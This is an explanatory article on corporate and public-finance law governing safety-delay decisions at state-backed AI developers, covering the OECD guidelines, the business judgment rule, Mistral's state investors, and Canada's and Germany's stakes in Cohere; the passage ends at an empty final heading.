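# Board accountability and safety decisions at state-backed AI developers

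## To whom directors answer when the state is an investor

The directors of a company decide what it makes, when it sells and how much risk it takes. Company law makes them answer for those decisions to the company first, and through it to the shareholders, who can vote them out or in some circumstances sue them on the company's behalf (a *derivative suit*). Government investment adds another line of accountability, because officials have to explain to auditors and parliament what happened to the public's money.

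France, Canada, the United States, China and some Gulf monarchies have put public money into firms that train artificial intelligence (AI) models or supply the chips for them. A *state-backed developer* is a company that builds AI models and either depends on government finance or has a government as a shareholder, directly or through a fund or public corporation. Besides the usual commercial questions, its board must decide whether to make a *safety delay*, a question that is unusually pressing in AI. A safety delay is a decision to postpone, restrict or cancel the training or release of a system because of a safety concern, at a commercial cost.

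Having a government as a shareholder mostly does not settle whom directors answer to, even though governments are supposed to care about the public as well as profit. Directors owe their duties to the company whoever owns it, and what a government can do about any particular decision depends on the form its backing takes.

### Four forms of state backing

A government can own a company outright, hold a controlling or minority stake, or pay for research and products without holding shares. The table shows what each form usually allows, though national law and the company's articles can change any of the entries.

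| | Full ownership | Controlling stake | Minority stake | Grants or purchase contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint directors | The whole board | Usually most of the board | Only by agreement with the company or other shareholders | No |
| Vote | All the votes | Enough to carry ordinary resolutions | In proportion to its shares | No |
| Instruct | Where statute or the legal form of the company allows it | The same, with regard for the other shareholders | No, apart from any vetoes it has negotiated | Only on what the contract covers |
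| Audit | State auditors usually have access to the company | Often the same | Mainly the state's own handling of its shares | The use of the grant, if the contract provides for it |
| Withhold money | Refuse new capital | Refuse new capital, though others may supply it | Stay out of the next funding round | Stop payments or decline to renew |

A state can control a company with less than half of its shares. The standard international text on the subject is the *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), a non-binding code first adopted in 2005 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. It treats a company as state-owned if the state exercises ownership or control. Control can come from a right to appoint most of the board or the chief executive, from a shareholders' agreement,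 or from a "golden share" (a special share that carries vetoes) if the vetoes are strong enough. A government with a 10% stake in an AI developer and a veto over major decisions may well count as its owner. Genuine regulation does not normally count as control, so a government does not become a developer's owner by blocking the release of a model through its AI regulator.

People tend to overrate a state shareholder's power to instruct directors. The OECD advises governments to set broad expectations, leave the company full operational autonomy, publish the areas in which they may give instructions, and keep accurate records of what they tell the company. Some company law goes further and removes the power. Section 76(1) of Germany's *Stock Corporation Act* (LawEuro's English text, 2021) has the management board run the company "on its own responsibility", so even a sole shareholder cannot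 order it to hold back a product. The managing directors of a German private limited company (GmbH), however, must follow shareholders' resolutions. A ministry that wants to be able to order a three-month delay should therefore check the company's legal form before the size of its own stake.

According to the OECD, a state shareholder's access to information should also be limited to what its holding gives it. This matters for a developer because the documents that bear on a safety delay are mostly internal test results, and being a government gives a 10% holder no special claim to see them.

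When the state holds no shares in a developer, its influence depends on the contract and can be slight. Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial group, has a framework agreement for software licences from Mistral AI, the Paris company that is Europe's best-known model developer. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) reports that the agreement runs for up to four years and has a ceiling of €140 million before tax. The supplier is a consortium of two IT service companies, Sopra Steria and Computacenter, not Mistral. If the buyers disliked how Mistral released its models, they could do little more than order fewer licences.

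### Care, loyalty and oversight

The wording of directors' duties varies by country, but the same three duties appear nearly everywhere. The *duty of care* requires directors to inform themselves and to decide with the diligence the law expects. The *duty of loyalty* requires them to act in good faith for the company, not for themselves or whoever appointed them. The *oversight duty* requires the board to set up a system that alerts it to serious risks, and to act on those alerts. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, lawyers call a claim for breach of the oversight duty a *Caremark claim*, after a 1996 judgment.

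Legal systems classify directors' duty of oversight differently. Fleischer's *Liability of Managing Directors under German Stock Corporation Law* places the duty to monitor under the duty of care, next to a separate duty to act lawfully. Delaware courts treat a failure of oversight as bad faith and therefore a breach of loyalty. The classification decides who pays, because Delaware allows a company's charter to exempt directors from damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones. This is why the cases over Blue Bell's ice cream and Boeing's aircraft were oversight cases.

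Directors owe their duties to the company, but statutes differ on whose interests count as the company's. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the common-law statutes on a scale. At one end, the company's interests are those of its shareholders, which in practice means their profit. Further along, directors must or may consider employees and other groups while pursuing that profit, as in the United Kingdom and, with more latitude, in Canada. At the far end, the other groups' interests count in their own right. The article covers companies that buy AI rather than build it, but the same duty applies to both. A statute's position on the scale matters when directors consider a delay for safety reasons, because the people a faulty AI system might hurt are often not shareholders, employees or customers.

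A *nominee director* is a director whom a particular shareholder, here the state, has put forward. The nominee normally has the same legal duties to the company as every other director. The OECD says that board members should not act as representatives of the constituencies that appointed them, and that state appointees should not be exempt from liability, in law or in practice. It applies the same principle to groups of companies, where a director of a subsidiary owes loyalty to that subsidiary and all its shareholders, not to the parent.

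A director should not vote for the interest of the shareholder who appointed them, because the board decides how to use all the shareholders' capital. Otherwise, any shareholder with a seat could spend the others' money on its own purposes. This rule matters more when the shareholder is a government, because governments have more purposes of their own than most shareholders do (jobs in a region, military supply, prestige, public safety) and so are more tempted to use the company to serve them.

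Suppose a civil servant nominated to the board of a state-backed developer learns that the next model has failed a test of whether it would help with cyberattacks. The ministry that regulates AI would want to know. The OECD, however, recommends that governments respect the confidentiality of board discussions, set strict limits on sharing information, and keep officials who make regulatory decisions about a company off its board. These are sensible protections against abuse, but they make a board seat a poor way to give the regulator early warning. A state that wants early warning needs a reporting law or a contract clause.

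The same guidelines still let the government set public policy objectives for a company it controls, provided that the objectives relate to the company's main business and are public. Directions should reach the board as published objectives of the enterprise, not informally from the minister through a nominee. The OECD adds that where there are private shareholders, their general meeting should approve any such objectives that are not already public.

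### The business judgment rule

Directors would make very few decisions if they faced damages for every one that turned out badly. Most legal systems therefore have some form of *business judgment rule*, under which courts do not second-guess a business decision made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, note that the rule is explicit in the United States and Germany, while in Britain and France procedural and evidentiary hurdles for claimants give directors similar protection.

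Delaware's version is a presumption about the directors. A case runs roughly as follows:

1. A shareholder, usually in a derivative suit, attacks a decision of the board.
2. The court presumes that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. The classic statement is in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984).
3. The shareholder has to rebut the presumption with facts that show, for example, self-dealing, fraud or gross negligence in gathering information.
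4. If the shareholder fails, the court leaves the decision alone, short of one with no rational business purpose at all. It does not ask whether the decision was wise.
5. If the shareholder succeeds, the burden moves to the directors, who must prove that what they did was fair to the company.

The leading example of a board that lost the presumption is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors had approved the sale of their company after a single short meeting, with few written materials. Helleringer and Möslein stress that the court found a breach in how the directors prepared for the decision, not in its substance. How much preparation is enough is partly a matter of business judgment, as a Delaware court later said explicitly in the RJR Nabisco litigation (1989). Boards may weigh the cost of gathering more information against its expected benefit.

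In 2005 Germany added its version of the business judgment rule to section 93(1) of the *Stock Corporation Act* (1965). Management board members do not breach the duty of care if, in taking a business decision, they could reasonably assume that they were acting on appropriate information and for the good of the company. Much like Delaware's rule, this requires a business decision, a proper purpose, freedom from conflicting interests and adequate information. Section 93(2) makes board members who breach their duties jointly and severally liable for the damage. Unlike in Delaware, they bear the burden of proof if it is disputed whether they took the care of a diligent manager.

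German lawyers disagree about how far that burden reaches. Under the prevailing view, a director must disprove both the breach of duty and the fault. Flaßhoff (2022), in *The Burden of Proof in Executive Body Liability*, argues that this view rests on a historic translation error and that directors need only disprove negligence. That reading would leave the company more to prove and bring the German rule closer to an American presumption. Until a court adopts it, a careful German board assumes the prevailing view applies. It keeps the test reports, minutes and written reasons, because a director who is sued years later will have to show what the board knew when it made the decision.

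The difference also affects who sues. In a German stock corporation, the supervisory board appoints and monitors the managers, and it normally has to bring the company's claim against them. The state's nominees usually sit on that board. They may have to decide whether to sue managers over a safety delay that their own ministry welcomed, and they must decide in the company's interest.

In both systems, directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they have a conflict of interest, are uninformed, break the law or never make a decision. *Business Judgment Rule*, an entry in the Max Planck encyclopaedia of European private law, records that conflicted directors fall outside the rule in the United States and in many European countries. In an AI company, the obvious conflicts are a bonus that depends on the launch date, or a director's stake in a competitor or a large customer.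 A state nominee who votes as the ministry orders also has a conflict. A board is uninformed if it never asked for the safety evaluation or received it an hour before the vote. It has no discretion to break the law, however profitable the breach. If a release goes ahead without a board decision because nobody put the question on the agenda, there is no judgment for a court to respect, and the board's conduct falls under the oversight duty.

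For AI developers, the information requirement is likely to be the contested one. Helleringer and Möslein expect it to tighten generally, because as AI analysis becomes cheap and accurate, directors who decide without it may no longer count as reasonably informed. They limit this thesis, however, because probabilities help with decisions under risk, where there are past cases to learn from, but much less under uncertainty, where there are none. A dangerous failure of a new kind of model is closer to uncertainty, so a figure of "2%" from a board's engineers is an opinion. A sensible board would ask how the engineers arrived at it, and a court applying either rule would probably be satisfied if the board asked and recorded the answer.

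### What public money adds

*Public-finance duties* are the rules on the use of public money: value for money, audit, reporting to parliament and, in some countries, liability for the loss of state assets. They fall mainly on the officials who hold the shares or sign the grants, and affect directors indirectly, through what those officials ask for. The OECD says these officials owe the public duties "not unlike the fiduciary duties of a board toward the shareholders". Officials and directors are therefore both fiduciaries, but for different beneficiaries. The OECD describes the ultimate purpose of state ownership as long-term value "for society", which is a wider aim than the director's.

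Judging value for money means asking whether the public got enough for what it spent, and whether the same sum would have done more good elsewhere. The assessment can include benefits that never appear in the company's accounts, such as safety, but somebody has to put a figure on them or at least argue for them. State auditors then check the answer. The OECD wants the state audit body's findings to be published and debated by the legislature. It also warns that such bodies exist to follow public funds and budgets rather than a company's operations as a whole, and that their work does not replace an independent external audit. A state auditor will readily notice that a state-backed developer missed a quarter's revenue, but few audit offices have the staff to judge whether the safety tests justified it.

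European Union law further constrains the state as an investor. The EU treaties forbid most state aid, meaning selective advantages from state resources that distort competition, unless the European Commission approves it. To decide whether an investment contains aid, the Commission and the courts ask whether a private investor of comparable size would have made it on the same terms. They disregard considerations that would matter only to a government, such as employment, technological sovereignty or public safety. They judge the investment on what the state knew when it invested, not on how it turned out. The easiest way for the state to pass the test is to invest at the same time and on the same terms as private investors who are putting in significant amounts of their own money. Otherwise, it needs a valuation or business plan from before the deal. If the investment fails the test and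 the Commission has not approved it, the company has to pay back the advantage with interest.

The OECD guidelines likewise recommend that state-controlled companies raise debt and equity on market terms and earn returns comparable to those of private competitors.

Mistral is a real example of a developer in which a state-owned investor has a minority holding. One of its shareholders is Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. Bpifrance's *Bilan d'activité 2025* (2026) lists the bank's own shareholders as the French state and Caisse des Dépôts. In a release on its agreement with Mistral, Caisse des Dépôts (2026) describes itself as a long-term investor in the service of the general interest. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists Bpifrance among the existing investors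 that took part and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the new ones. Samsung Electronics led the round, and the co-leaders included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, identifies as the European Commission's. The private firm EQT manages the fund.

The announcement gives no figure for Bpifrance's stake in Mistral, and Electron Libre's *The BPI's opaque dual investment in Mistral AI* reported that the amounts of the bank's first two investments were confidential. All the investors in the September 2026 round together bought at most about 14% of the company (€3 billion out of €21 billion). A year earlier, Mistral had told reporters that its founders jointly kept majority control, according to Columbia Gorge News. Bpifrance is therefore a minority shareholder.

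Bpifrance's investment in Mistral would probably pass the private-investor test if the bank paid the same price for the same rights as Samsung and the several large funds in the round, but the terms are not public. It is less clear how much influence the bank gained. Minority investors can negotiate for a seat. When the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became the largest shareholder in September 2025, its finance chief joined Mistral's strategic committee, according to Capital Brief's *ASML becomes biggest Mistral shareholder*. Under the OECD's definition, Mistral is not a state-owned enterprise unless an unpublished agreement gives the state control. Bpifrance is one, because the OECD's guidelines cover state-owned banks.

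Mistral therefore answers for the public's share to Bpifrance, which answers to the state and Caisse des Dépôts, which in turn answer to parliament. In a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, a member asked the commissioner for state holdings, Alexis Zajdenweber, whether it was normal that no complete public list of Bpifrance's holdings existed. He confirmed that there was none for its investments in other funds and said such confidentiality was usual in the industry. A committee of inquiry of the Assemblée nationale later inspected Bpifrance on site, which it described as a first. If parliament has this much difficulty learning what the bank owns, it is far from being able to review when one of those companies decides to release a model.

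### The standard example

Legal systems are easier to compare when each is applied to the same decision. The example here and all its numbers are invented.

A developer has a new model ready for release, but its safety team has found a weakness and wants three months to fix it. The delay would cost the company 200 million in lost revenue (the currency does not matter). It would also remove a 2% risk of a serious incident that would cost the company 3 billion and people outside the company 12 billion.

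Whether to wait depends on whose losses the directors count. The delay avoids an expected loss of 60 million for the company (a 2% chance of losing 3 billion) and 240 million for outsiders (a 2% chance of losing 12 billion).

| Whose losses count | Cost of the delay | Expected loss avoided | Balance | Risk above which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | 200 million | 60 million | −140 million | 6.7% |
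| The company and outsiders | 200 million | 300 million | +100 million | 1.3% |
| A state with 10% of the shares, counting outsiders | 20 million | 246 million | +226 million | 0.16% |

Delay costs the company 200 million and saves it 60 million, so a board that considers only the company releases the model. Delay also spares outsiders 240 million, so a board that counted everybody would wait. The state shareholder bears a tenth of the company's cost, or 20 million, and gains a tenth of its saving, or 6 million, plus the full 240 million that outsiders are spared. It therefore has a stronger interest in waiting than a board that counted everybody.

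The last column gives the risk at which the answer changes. Between 1.3% and 6.7%, a delay is good for the public and bad for the company, and the risk in the example falls in that range. The bottom row shows that a state with 10% of the shares favours delay once the risk exceeds 0.16%, which is too low a threshold for society as a whole. At a risk of 0.5%, for example, waiting would cost 200 million and avoid only 75 million of expected loss in all, but the state would still favour it because the other shareholders would bear nine tenths of the cost. The state's threshold rises to about 0.7% if it holds half the shares, and reaches 1.3%, the right level for everyone together, only if it holds them all. A small public stake thus gives a government a reason to ask for more caution than the public interest warrants. Private shareholders therefore have some ground to fear a director who votes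 by the state's calculation, even when the state's motives are good, and this is the case for the nominee rule.

Liability is one way to bring the company's decision closer to the one that is best for the public without changing whom directors serve. If the company had to compensate enough of the outsiders' losses that an incident would cost it 10 billion instead of 3 billion, the expected loss would equal the 200 million and the board would be indifferent. This works only up to the amount the company can pay, so a developer that an incident would bankrupt can ignore any losses beyond its assets.

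The state could also pay the company to wait. A grant of 140 million would leave the company no worse off for waiting, and the public would still gain 100 million. This is easy to defend as value for money if the auditors accept the 2%. It is harder to defend under the EU test, because no private holder of 10% would pay 140 million to delay the company's product. The grant would look like state aid, and the government would need the Commission's approval or some other legal ground for it. If the state controls the company, it could instead put a safety objective in the company's published mandate. That would cost the treasury nothing at first, but private shareholders would bear part of the cost and are entitled to know about it beforehand.

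### Why directors may still release

The example would be a fairly easy case for a Delaware court. If the board read the safety team's report, asked questions, had no conflicts and honestly believed that releasing the model was best for the company, the presumption protects it, even if the outcome with a 2% chance occurs. A German board would also be protected, though it would have to prove the facts. Neither court would excuse the board if the release itself broke a safety law. On these numbers, the directors have met their duty, and they owe nothing as directors to the people to whom the 240 million belongs.

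The rule would very likely protect a delay as well. Boards may consider the long term, and they have legitimate business reasons to wait if customers would leave after an incident, regulators would react to one, or staff would resign over the release. American courts have readily accepted reasons of this kind. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs complained that the club was forgoing income because its president would not install lights for night games, partly out of concern for the neighbourhood. The Illinois court declined to interfere and observed that the state of the neighbourhood might matter to the club in the long run. Directors who delay a model and record how the delay serves the company are in much the same position. Their position is weaker if they instead record that the delay costs the company 140 million and that they chose it for the public's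 benefit, especially where the law equates the company's interest with the shareholders'.

Directors have more discretion than the table suggests because the estimate is uncertain. If the chance of failure is 2%, the company should release, and if it is 7%, the company should wait out of self-interest alone. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented failure to within five percentage points, so an honest board could decide either way, and the law does not require one choice over the other.

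In practice, incentives determine whose interests directors put first. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* quotes an earlier writer's view that directors have "limited incentives to prioritize other groups" than shareholders, and the best-interests duty meant to discipline them is rarely enforced. The money lost through a delay is also easier to see than the harm it prevents. The 200 million will be missing from the next set of results, where shareholders, journalists and state auditors can all notice. If the delay succeeds, nothing happens, and the directors cannot show that any harm would have occurred without it.

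Experience makes this worse, because 98 releases in 100 cause no incident. A board that takes the same gamble on ten models in a row still has about an 82% chance of seeing no incident at all, and it will have earned 2 billion more than a cautious competitor. Its directors will have an excellent record and minutes to support every decision, even though each release had an expected net cost to society of 100 million.

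## Canada's stake in Cohere

On 29 October 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced that the federal government would buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, said the deal was probably the largest equity commitment the federal government has ever made to a technology company.

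The purchase is part of a funding round in which Cohere (2026) hopes to raise up to C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, leads the round. The American chip maker Nvidia is investing again, and so is Prosperity7 Ventures, which belongs to the oil company Saudi Aramco. According to Reuters' *Kanadische Cohere übernimmt deutsche KI-Firma Aleph Alpha* (2026), investors valued Cohere at US$6.8 billion in the summer of 2025, a little over C$9 billion at the time. The valuation has nearly quadrupled since then.

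Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, told BetaKit that the money comes through the Canada Development Investment Corporation, which Ottawa used to buy the Trans Mountain oil pipeline in 2018. This *Crown corporation*, a company that the federal state wholly owns, will hold the shares instead of the cabinet. Its board decides how to use them, while Cohere's board decides when to release a model. The law lets the cabinet give orders to the Crown corporation's board but not to Cohere's.

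Ottawa was involved with Cohere well before October 2026. In March 2025 the government finalised up to C$240 million for a C$725 million computing project (Government of Canada, 2025). The official register, *Grants and Contributions*, lists this as a partially and conditionally repayable contribution, so Cohere may have to pay some of it back. The state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC) has been an investor in the company since 2025. In August 2025 the government also signed a memorandum on using Cohere's products in the public service (*Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025).

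The state may have the most influence over safety as a customer. A department that buys a model can ask for the test results first and decline to install the model if they are bad, a right that a small shareholder does not have.

### The published conditions

The government published a list of commitments that Cohere made in return for the money. The table shows those that Global News reported and their likely effect on a safety delay.

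| Commitment | Likely effect on a safety delay |
|---|---|
| Keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada | None directly, though it keeps the board under Canadian company law |
| Create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada | Mild pressure against, because lost revenue slows hiring |
| Commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030 | Mild pressure against, because the company needs sales to pay for it |
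| Invest in research partnerships and create openings for students and graduates | None |
| Continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Possibly some outside testing, but no published duty to wait for the results |
| Report regularly on these commitments | Depends on what the company has promised the institute |

Only the commitment to the Safety Institute concerns safety, and its published wording requires very little. A joint research paper would satisfy "continue working with". The government set up the institute in 2024 to do research and testing, and did not give it the power to block a release. A binding commitment would specify which models the institute sees, how long before release it sees them and what Cohere must do if a model does badly in a test. People outside the deal cannot tell whether the contract contains such a clause.

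By contrast, the commitments on jobs and computing include numbers, and the one on computing has a date, so an official can check them without knowing anything about AI. A report to the government will show if Cohere falls behind on hiring, but probably not if it cuts a week from its safety testing.

### The size of the stake and what comes with it

The government has not stated what percentage it will own, according to HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*. BetaKit reports that the C$35.7 billion valuation is "post-money", meaning it includes the new investment. If Ottawa pays the full C$1.6 billion at that valuation, it will own about 4.5% of the company (1.6 divided by 35.7). Its share will be smaller until it pays the last instalment, and could end up higher or lower if later instalments are priced differently. This estimate excludes the shares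 held by BDC and by PSP Investments, which manages federal employees' pensions.

A 4.5% holding gives the Crown corporation little power by itself. Under both the federal and the Ontario company statutes, shareholders need 5% of the votes to make the directors call a meeting, so the corporation would probably need another shareholder's support even to do that. A shareholder's statutory right to information covers the annual accounts but not the results of safety tests. Any greater influence would have to come from the contract.

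Solomon told BetaKit that the investment gives Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". This could mean a seat on the board, a right to attend its meetings without voting, regular briefings, or just informal access for the minister to Cohere's chief executive. Cohere's announcement mentions no board seat and no veto. If the government had won a veto over selling the company or moving its headquarters abroad, it would have had an obvious reason to announce it, since keeping Cohere Canadian is the main political argument for the deal. The government has most likely negotiated protection for the headquarters and some access to information, but this is a guess.

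Even a board seat would not give the minister "control", because a nominee director owes the same duty to Cohere as the other directors.

Solomon told BetaKit that the government will pay in stages as Cohere meets milestones, and that "jobs and revenue targets are key". He would not give the targets. It is unclear whether the minister or the Crown corporation decides if Cohere has met one, and whether a missed target postpones, reduces or cancels the payment.

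### The case for secrecy and the critics

BetaKit later asked Solomon how much Canadians should expect to learn about the terms. He called it "an absolutely vital question" but defended withholding them. He said that the terms are commercially sensitive and that the government is negotiating other investments and does not want to reveal its position to those companies. He added that the Crown corporation carries out due diligence, so it has checked the deal even if the public cannot.

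The concern about other negotiations is a good reason to keep some of the terms confidential, because the next company would ask for the same discount or revenue target if it knew what Ottawa had accepted from Cohere. The argument is much weaker for the terms that matter to a safety decision. Disclosing whether the state has a board seat, or whether Cohere must show its models to the Safety Institute before release, would reveal little about price. The United States disclosed that its stake in the chip maker Intel was passive and came without a board seat. Due diligence protects the taxpayer against a bad purchase, but Parliament cannot learn from it what the government can do with the shares afterwards.

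The Financial Administration Act, which governs Crown corporations, gives the minister some support. It allows a minister to keep information from Parliament if the minister judges that publishing it would harm a corporation's commercial interests.

Critics have attacked both the secrecy and the investment. According to BetaKit, some people in the industry question whether the government should be picking winners. In the House of Commons, the Conservative member David Bexte asked why a company with "deep-pocketed investors lining up" needed public money on undisclosed terms. Juno News' *Carney's $1.6B Cohere deal sparks Liberal insider controversy* reports that he also pointed to Dominic Barton, a partner at Radical Ventures, which was an early investor in Cohere. The government had recently appointed Barton to chair Invest in Canada, a federal investment-promotion agency. The Crown corporation,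 not Invest in Canada, made the investment, and the article gives no evidence that Barton was involved. Publishing how the corporation handled conflicts of interest would be the easiest way to settle the matter.

Bexte's question about need is harder to answer. If private investors would have supplied the same C$1.6 billion at the same price, the public money bought only a share of the profits and the commitments in the table. The commitments are therefore most of the public benefit the government can claim, and their value depends on how well they are enforced.

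Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry, is the best-known critic. According to BetaKit, he objects that the October deal undermines the case for strategic government investments. He had explained his broader view to a Commons committee that spring. Cohere had used the earlier C$240 million to contract an American company, CoreWeave, to operate a data centre in Ontario. In Global News' *Canada hasn't yet left the 'locker room' in AI race, experts warn*, Balsillie calls this an "own goal" because the profits and intellectual property went to CoreWeave and the data came under American law.

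His objection is that Canada subsidised a Canadian company without securing what it wanted from the subsidy. The new commitments only partly answer it. Cohere must now commit C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure in Canada, but its chief AI officer, Joëlle Pineau, told BetaKit that this includes partnering with other infrastructure companies. No published condition requires those companies to be Canadian. The same criticism applies to safety. Owning shares in a developer will not make it careful, so a government that wants it to be careful has to write that into the contract.

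### What Cohere's directors owe

Cohere has to remain a Canadian corporation, but the published commitment does not specify which statute applies. As a Toronto company, it is likely to be incorporated under either the federal *Canada Business Corporations Act* or Ontario's *Business Corporations Act*. The choice makes little difference for most purposes, because both statutes impose the usual duties of loyalty and care and require directors to serve "the best interests of the corporation". The Supreme Court of Canada has explained what that phrase means in two decisions.

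*Peoples Department Stores v. Wise* (2004) arose from the bankruptcy of two retail chains, Wise Stores and the larger Peoples chain, which Wise had bought. The three Wise brothers, who were directors of both, introduced a joint purchasing system. Peoples bought much of the stock for both chains, and Wise ended up owing it a large sum. After the bankruptcies, the trustee for Peoples sued the brothers for its creditors' losses. The Court dismissed the claim. It held that directors owe their loyalty to the corporation, even when it is close to insolvency and its creditors have the most to lose. It added that the corporation's best interests are not simply those of the shareholders, and that directors may also consider employees, creditors, consumers, governments and the environment.

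The Court also adopted a form of the business judgment rule. Canadian judges do not demand a perfect decision, but they do ask whether it was a reasonable one in light of what the directors knew or ought to have known. This is a slightly closer look than a Delaware court takes. A board that chose one of several reasonable options on good information is safe in either place. Canadian companies, however, cannot use their articles to excuse directors from liability for carelessness, as Delaware companies can, so a Cohere director who never read the safety report has more to worry about. (Insurance usually covers much of the worry.)

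*BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008) concerned the parent of Bell Canada, the telecoms company whose venture arm is now investing in Cohere. BCE's board had accepted a buyout that offered shareholders a premium of about 40%. The buyout would have added heavy debt to Bell Canada, and its existing bonds lost about a fifth of their market value. The bondholders argued that the board had treated them unfairly. The Court sided with the board and held that no group's interests automatically come first. Directors must decide what serves the corporation over the long term and treat the people its decisions affect fairly, in keeping with the corporation's duties as a "responsible corporate citizen". If they do that and their choice is within a reasonable range, courts defer to it.

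In 2019 Parliament wrote much of this into section 122(1.1) of the federal Act. Directors may consider the interests of shareholders, employees, retirees and pensioners, creditors, consumers and governments, as well as the environment and the corporation's long-term interests, when deciding what is best for the corporation. The Ontario statute has no such list, but the Supreme Court's reasoning also applies to its similar wording.

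When making a safety decision, directors "may" consider the interests listed in the section, but nobody can sue them merely for leaving one out. The list does not mention members of the public who are neither customers nor employees. But it is not exhaustive, and a board could consider them through the company's long-term interests or the idea of a responsible corporate citizen. Governments are on the list, so a Cohere director may give weight to Ottawa's wish for a cautious release as one interest among several, and could do so even if Ottawa owned no shares.

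Canadian law has no close equivalent to the Caremark claim. If a board had no system for learning about dangerous test results, a court would mainly consider whether the directors had breached their duty of care.

### What the Crown corporation's directors owe

The board of the Canada Development Investment Corporation operates under Part X of the *Financial Administration Act*. Section 115 gives its directors the same two duties as the directors of an ordinary company, in nearly the same words. It also requires them to comply with any directive to the corporation. A directive is a formal order from the cabinet, and the process for issuing one runs as follows:

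1. The minister responsible for the corporation consults its board on the content and effect of the proposed directive.
2. The minister recommends it to the cabinet, which may issue it under section 89 if it believes that the directive is in the public interest.
3. The minister lays a copy before both Houses of Parliament within 15 sitting days. This can wait until the corporation has carried out the directive if earlier publication would harm its commercial interests.
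4. The directors must implement the directive promptly and efficiently.

If the cabinet directed the board to sell the Cohere shares at a loss, the directors' duty to comply would conflict with their duty of loyalty. The Act resolves this conflict by deeming compliance with a directive to be in the best interests of the corporation. Directors who carry out the directive honestly and with reasonable care are not accountable for the consequences. The ministers who issued the directive would be responsible for the loss and would have to defend their decision in Parliament.

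This power lets the government, as shareholder, pursue a public purpose at the corporation's expense, but only in writing and under its own name. The arrangement works because the state owns all the shares, so no private investor's money is at stake. Cabinets have tended to use the power for administrative matters, such as bringing Crown corporations' pension plans and travel expenses into line with those of the civil service in 2014 and 2015.

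The power does not extend to Cohere, because Part X covers only companies that the state wholly owns and Canada's stake is 4.5%. The cabinet could direct the Crown corporation to vote its Cohere shares in favour of a safety policy, to ask for test results or to make such a policy a condition of any further investment, but it could not direct Cohere to hold back a model. The deeming rule would not protect a nominee on Cohere's board who voted as the cabinet wished, because it applies only to the Crown corporation's directors.

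Part X also requires an outside auditor to check the corporation's accounts every year. The Auditor General, who audits the federal government for Parliament, does this for most Crown corporations, often jointly with a private firm. At least once every ten years, the corporation must also undergo a *special examination*, in which an examiner checks whether its systems give reasonable assurance that it safeguards its assets, manages its resources economically and efficiently, and operates effectively. The corporation must publish the report.

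In a special examination of the Cohere investment, examiners could usefully check whether the corporation valued the company properly, whether it verified the milestones before paying, and whether anyone monitored the commitment to work with the Safety Institute. They could not assess whether buying the shares was a good idea, because the Act bars them from judging the merits of a business or policy decision, a limit much like the business judgment rule. Part X would also give them no authority to review how Cohere tests its models. Because examinations take place every ten years, the first to cover the stake may come long after the decisions most worth checking, though the minister, the board or the Auditor General can ask for an earlier one.

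### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Another government is acquiring rights in Cohere. In April 2026 Cohere announced that it would merge with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company once described as Germany's answer to OpenAI, which has since given up building large general-purpose models. Reuters cited a report that Cohere's side would hold about 90% of the combined business. Schwarz Group, a shareholder of Aleph Alpha, promised to put US$600 million into Cohere's next funding round, and Cohere agreed to use Schwarz's data centres. Because Schwarz is both an investor and a supplier, a director from Schwarz would have an interest to declare whenever the board discussed how much computing to buy from the group, and possibly when it discussed delaying a product that would run in its data centres.

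The companies signed the final agreement in September. Cohere and Aleph Alpha (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", along with oversight mechanisms to reinforce "operational control, accountability, and compliance" in both countries. They did not explain what these are, and gave details only about where the business would be based (headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, research in Heidelberg) and the senior posts for Aleph Alpha's leaders. In this context, *sovereignty* means that customers keep control of their data and do not depend on American suppliers. A company could meet such safeguards and still release a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks.

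Reports in late November described the German government's plan to take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro. Despite the price, the stake carries extensive special rights, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (2026). The digital ministry described these rights as guarantees that protect digital sovereignty, and said the company was committing to jobs, research and investment in Germany. The ministry is also considering a larger investment. *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*, which relays a *Der Spiegel* story, reports that the money could come from a secret €4 billion item in the 2027 federal budget that journalists had linked to a different company.

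Germany may therefore obtain more formal power for one euro than Canada does for C$1.6 billion. A share's price mostly reflects its claim on the profits, and a government can negotiate vetoes without buying much of that claim. If the German rights include a strong enough veto over major decisions, they would amount to a golden share, and Cohere might count as a state-owned enterprise under the OECD's guidelines. But nothing either government has described concerns the safety of the models.

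The merger does not seem to have closed. In September the companies still needed regulatory approval and expected to complete the deal before the end of the year. Solomon has since spoken of Cohere "after it merged with Aleph Alpha", and the announcement of the funding round also describes the companies as combined. But on 26 November dpa-AFX still described the merger as agreed, and neither company appears to have announced its completion. Until the merger closes, Aleph Alpha's managers answer to its existing shareholders. Afterwards, if the business remains a GmbH, Cohere will be able to instruct them and could hold back a model that they had built in Heidelberg.

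### The three-month delay in Canada

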